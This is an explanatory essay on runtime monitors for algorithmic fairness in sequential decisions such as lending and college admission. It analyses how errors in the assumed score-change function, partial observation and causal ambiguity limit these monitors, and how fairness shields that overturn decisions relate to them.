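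A later version of the lending simulator could provide a harder test. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) adds a drift of −1, 0 or +1 to represent influences on a person's qualifications other than the bank's decision. The monitor would not record these changes. If they steadily lowered one group's average by a full point over 10,000 applications, the final estimate would be about half a point too high, which is outside the monitor's stated error of 0.30. Henzinger and colleagues did not run the monitor with a wrong or incomplete change function, so their experiments do not show how large an error in Δ it can tolerate.

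## The case for checking systems after deployment, and what later work adds

Henzinger and colleagues give two reasons for monitoring a system that its designers have already tried to make fair. The first is that design relies on prediction. To keep a lending rule fair over time, for example, designers must predict who will apply, who will repay and how scores will respond. They point out that the models behind such predictions are rarely perfect and that conditions can change after deployment. A remedy based on a wrong prediction may make the bias worse. Mallik made a similar point to Könighofer in June 2023, saying that most work on bias uses static measures, which require a model of the system and are vulnerable to changes while it runs. He described monitoring as a complement to these measures.

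The paper compares this with control theory. An open-loop controller follows a plan fixed in advance, like a heater on a timer. A closed-loop controller measures the result and adjusts, like a thermostat, so it copes much better with errors in the model. But a monitor supplies only the measurement, and someone still has to change the lending policy in time. Loans can take years to repay, so a bank may make thousands more under the same policy before the effect on scores is visible. The comparison works better for attention allocation, where the effect appears at the next step.

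The second reason is that an outside body could run the monitor, because it doesn't use the bank's model. In an interview with the IMDEA Software Institute in December 2024, Mallik said that the monitors "do not require any knowledge about the monitored system" and can therefore serve as independent watchdogs.

### What a watchdog needs to know

Taken literally, that claim is too strong for the 2023 monitor, which needs every applicant's group, score, decision and outcome, and the change function Δ. A watchdog would probably get most of these records from the bank and would have to trust them. If the bank left out 100 defaults in a group of 1,000 people, the recorded net shift would be 0.1 too high.

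The best reply is that Δ describes how events change people's scores, not how the bank chooses borrowers. Someone can know that a default lowers a score by one point without knowing who will get a loan. So the claim holds in a narrower form, which is that the monitor needs no knowledge of the agent's policy.

Some assumption about how the population changes is also unavoidable. *Algorithmic Fairness* illustrates this with coins that always land tails up to some unknown toss and always land heads afterwards. An observer who has seen only tails cannot tell whether the switch will ever come, or whether the long-run share of heads will be 0 or 1. The survey calls a monitor for this case impossible, though strictly one could always output the whole range from 0 to 1, which would be correct but useless. Estimating the current bias is also hard, because if the bias can change arbitrarily between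 tosses, each coin is tossed only once. The share of heads so far needs no such assumption, because the observer has seen every toss. An auditor who only wants to know what share of each group a bank has accepted to date therefore does not need Δ.

For the score gap, Δ has to account for more than repayments and defaults. The lending model draws each applicant at random from the whole group, so a change in the group's average also changes the next applicant's expected score. But if a group of 1,000 has an average score of 5, and 100 members with an average of 3 stop applying, the average among the remaining 900 is about 5.22. The net shift stays the same because no loan event records their departure. The paper gives a similar example, in which dissatisfied users stop using a voice assistant. A monitor would need records of who left to track such changes.

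### When the change function is wrong

More data reduces the random error in the monitor's estimate, but it doesn't correct a mistake in Δ. Suppose a default lowers a borrower's score by two points, but Δ subtracts only one. In a group of 10,000 people with scores from 0 to 10, if a steady 10% of applications end in default, the monitor misses a 0.1-point fall in the group's average score for every 10,000 applications. This calculation ignores borrowers already at or near the lowest score.

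The estimate of the starting average absorbs half of the missed change, because it averages over the whole run. The other half remains as an error in the current average. The table compares this error with the 95% bound from Theorem 3.3, using the tighter spread parameter σ² = 25:

| Applications from the group | Fall missed by Δ | Resulting overestimate | Stated error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.136 |
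| 40,000 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.068 |
| 90,000 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

Shortly before 20,000 applications, the overestimate exceeds the bound. After that, the interval will usually miss the true average, and it keeps narrowing. An observer who takes a narrow interval as a sign of reliability would trust the monitor most when its error is largest.

The monitor's own data can reveal some errors of this kind, although the paper doesn't propose such a check. If Δ is right, all the corrected scores have the same expected value, so their average should be about the same early and late in the run. After 90,000 applications, there should be at least a 90% probability that the averages for the first and second halves differ by no more than 0.13. In the example they would differ by about 0.45. That would show that Δ is wrong, but not whether the cause is the penalty for default or some outside influence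 on scores.

Restarting the monitor from time to time would also limit the error. If it used only the latest 10,000 applications, the overestimate would stay near 0.05, within the bound of 0.136. However, the interval would be three times as wide as the one after 90,000 applications.

### A gap does not show who caused it

The authors sometimes blur the difference between the state of the population, which φ measures, and the bank's conduct. According to the 2023 paper's conclusion, the monitor estimates how biased the agent's policy was up to the present. In both interviews, Mallik also speaks of bias in the system or its decisions up to that point. Those would be findings about the bank, which a difference in average credit scores does not establish.

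Even knowing how much the gap has changed since monitoring began doesn't show why it changed. Suppose a bank lends to 500 people in a group of 1,000. If 400 repay and 100 default, the group's average rises by 0.3. If a large local employer closes just after the bank makes the same loans, and only 250 people repay, the average stays the same. The bank has acted the same way in both cases, but the gap to a better-off group is 0.3 points wider in the second.

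To determine what the bank caused, an investigator has to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. A simulation can run two banks on the same starting population and compare them. A real bank has only one history, so the investigator needs an experiment or a causal model, and a causal model brings back some of the assumptions that monitoring was meant to avoid. An alarm from the monitor is therefore a good reason to investigate a bank but weak evidence of discrimination.

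ISTA's *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2026), the notice for Kueffner's thesis defence on 16 June 2026, describes three kinds of monitor in the thesis. The first is for long-run group fairness in Markov chains. The second is for the changing welfare of a population, the subject of the 2023 paper. The third is for individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. It compares each new decision with all earlier ones, so the main difficulty is doing this fast enough. The method works on any system, although someone still has to define which applicants count as similar. It could detect that a bank had refused one applicant and accepted a near-identical one, regardless of how average scores changed.

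### College admission and hidden information

The 2023 paper ends by listing its limits. It uses only one feature per person, though the authors expect that extending it to several would require no new techniques. It also requires perfect observation, which rules out college admission as simulated by D'Amour and colleagues. In a common version of the problem, applicants can spend money, for instance on private tuition, to reach the college's cut-off. Someone who sees only the exam results cannot tell how much that spending raised a score.

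Later in 2023, Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik argued in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* that an outside monitor will often see only part of a system's state, such as an applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. They model the system as a Markov chain whose states the monitor can't fully observe.

They use two coins to show why this is difficult. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time, and the observer can't see which coin is in use. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, heads and tails balance out. If someone instead picks a coin once and keeps using it, the observer sees only that coin's results and learns nothing about the other.

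To rule out the second case, the authors assume that the chain keeps returning to every state and that it starts in its stationary distribution. In this distribution, the probability of being in each state stays the same from step to step. They argue that a system that has run for a long time will satisfy the second assumption. The monitor also needs an upper limit on the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the chain's starting state to stop affecting its current state. The number of observations needed for a given precision grows in proportion to this limit.

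In their lending example, the simulated system had 171 states, and they calculated a cautious mixing-time limit of about 170,590 steps. The first quantity they monitored was the probability that the next applicant belongs to group A and gets a loan, minus the same probability for group B. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations. Each application produces at least three, so a bank with 1,000 applications a day could need up to about 3,700 years. Estimating the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates would take about a trillion observations, because calculating a rate involves division, which magnifies the error.

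The estimates did much better than these bounds suggest. After about 700 million steps they had nearly settled, while the interval still covered every possible value. In a second example, a random walk on the corners of a cube, replacing a cautious mixing-time limit of 205 steps with a sharper one of 7.45 makes the interval for a single probability about one-fifth as wide. But finding a sharp limit generally requires knowledge of the system that an outside watchdog may lack.

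The monitor in this work can handle hidden states and does not need Δ, but it adds the requirement that the probabilities governing the system stay fixed. Henzinger and colleagues leave systems with changing probabilities for future work.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness*, by Henzinger and colleagues, returns to college admission and measures its "social burden", the average amount that truly qualified students spend to get in. If half of them spend nothing, 30% spend one unit and 20% spend two, the burden is 0.7 units. Over ten simulated runs, the monitor's average output was centred on the true value. An update took 53.8 microseconds on average.

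This version leaves out the difficulty that the 2023 paper raised. The monitor's input includes who is truly qualified and exactly how much each qualified student spends, and the spending probabilities never change. This version shows that the specification language can express social burden, but not how to measure it from exam results alone. The tests also use an artificial Markov chain instead of admission records. In other work, researchers have tested stream-based monitors, which evaluate a fairness formula as decisions arrive, on real data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

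### From warning to intervention

The last item on the 2023 list was to combine monitoring with intervention. The group's answer so far is the shield, a program that watches another system's decisions and can overturn them. *Fairness shields* (Cano Cordoba, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents four algorithms that aim to meet a fairness criterion at the lowest total cost of intervention. One guarantees fairness at the end of a fixed period, and the other three at regular intervals. All four need a probability distribution over future decisions and the costs of changing them. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger and colleagues count this as a limitation, since their monitors can work without such knowledge.

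These shields can switch abruptly from doing nothing to taking full control. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a shield that instead overturns decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record of past decisions becomes less fair. Suppose a bank accepts 70% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B. If the shield overturns 23% of acceptances in group A and 23% of refusals in group B, both acceptance rates become about 54%. If the groups are the same size, the shield changes 15% of all decisions. Cano and colleagues prove that the difference in acceptance rates converges to a chosen target if the shield's probability of intervening has the right value at that target. In this example, the value needed for equal acceptance rates is 23%.

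They also bound the risk of unfairness during a run, though the printed formula gives a loose bound. Suppose a system makes a single series of yes-or-no decisions, such as which of two companies' adverts to show, with a long-run target of 50% and a tolerated range of 40% to 60%. The formula's bound on the chance of being outside that range at a given step falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The formula also applies only if the decision-maker's own rate already lies within the range. To design a shield, they calculate the risk exactly for the early steps and use the formula for the rest of the run.

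If the decision-maker's behaviour changes in an unknown way, the shield can no longer guarantee a particular long-run average, but it can still keep the average within a range that depends on how strongly it intervenes. For two of the settings that Cano and colleagues simulated, their theorem gives ranges of 25% to 75% and about 43% to 57%. In a simulation where the probability of a "yes" rose and fell around 65%, the shields helped keep the average near its target.

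Both kinds of shield act on decisions, whereas φ measures what has happened to the population, and improving one can worsen the other. The energy shield for two groups uses each applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the credit score, so it overturns the refusal of a weak applicant as readily as that of a strong one. Under the 2023 lending rules, a loan lowers a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is below one half. If the shield turned 100 refusals into loans for people with a 40% chance of repaying, their group's total score would fall by an expected 20 points, which is an average of 0.02 per person in a group of 1,000. The shield could equalise acceptance rates while widening the score gap, the kind of harm Liu and colleagues described in 2018.

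A shield designed to reduce φ would have to predict, before each loan, how the decision is likely to change the borrower's score. The monitor doesn't need that prediction because it waits for the outcome. Combining the two would therefore require estimating each applicant's chance of repayment, which would reintroduce some of the modelling error that led Henzinger and colleagues to propose monitoring.
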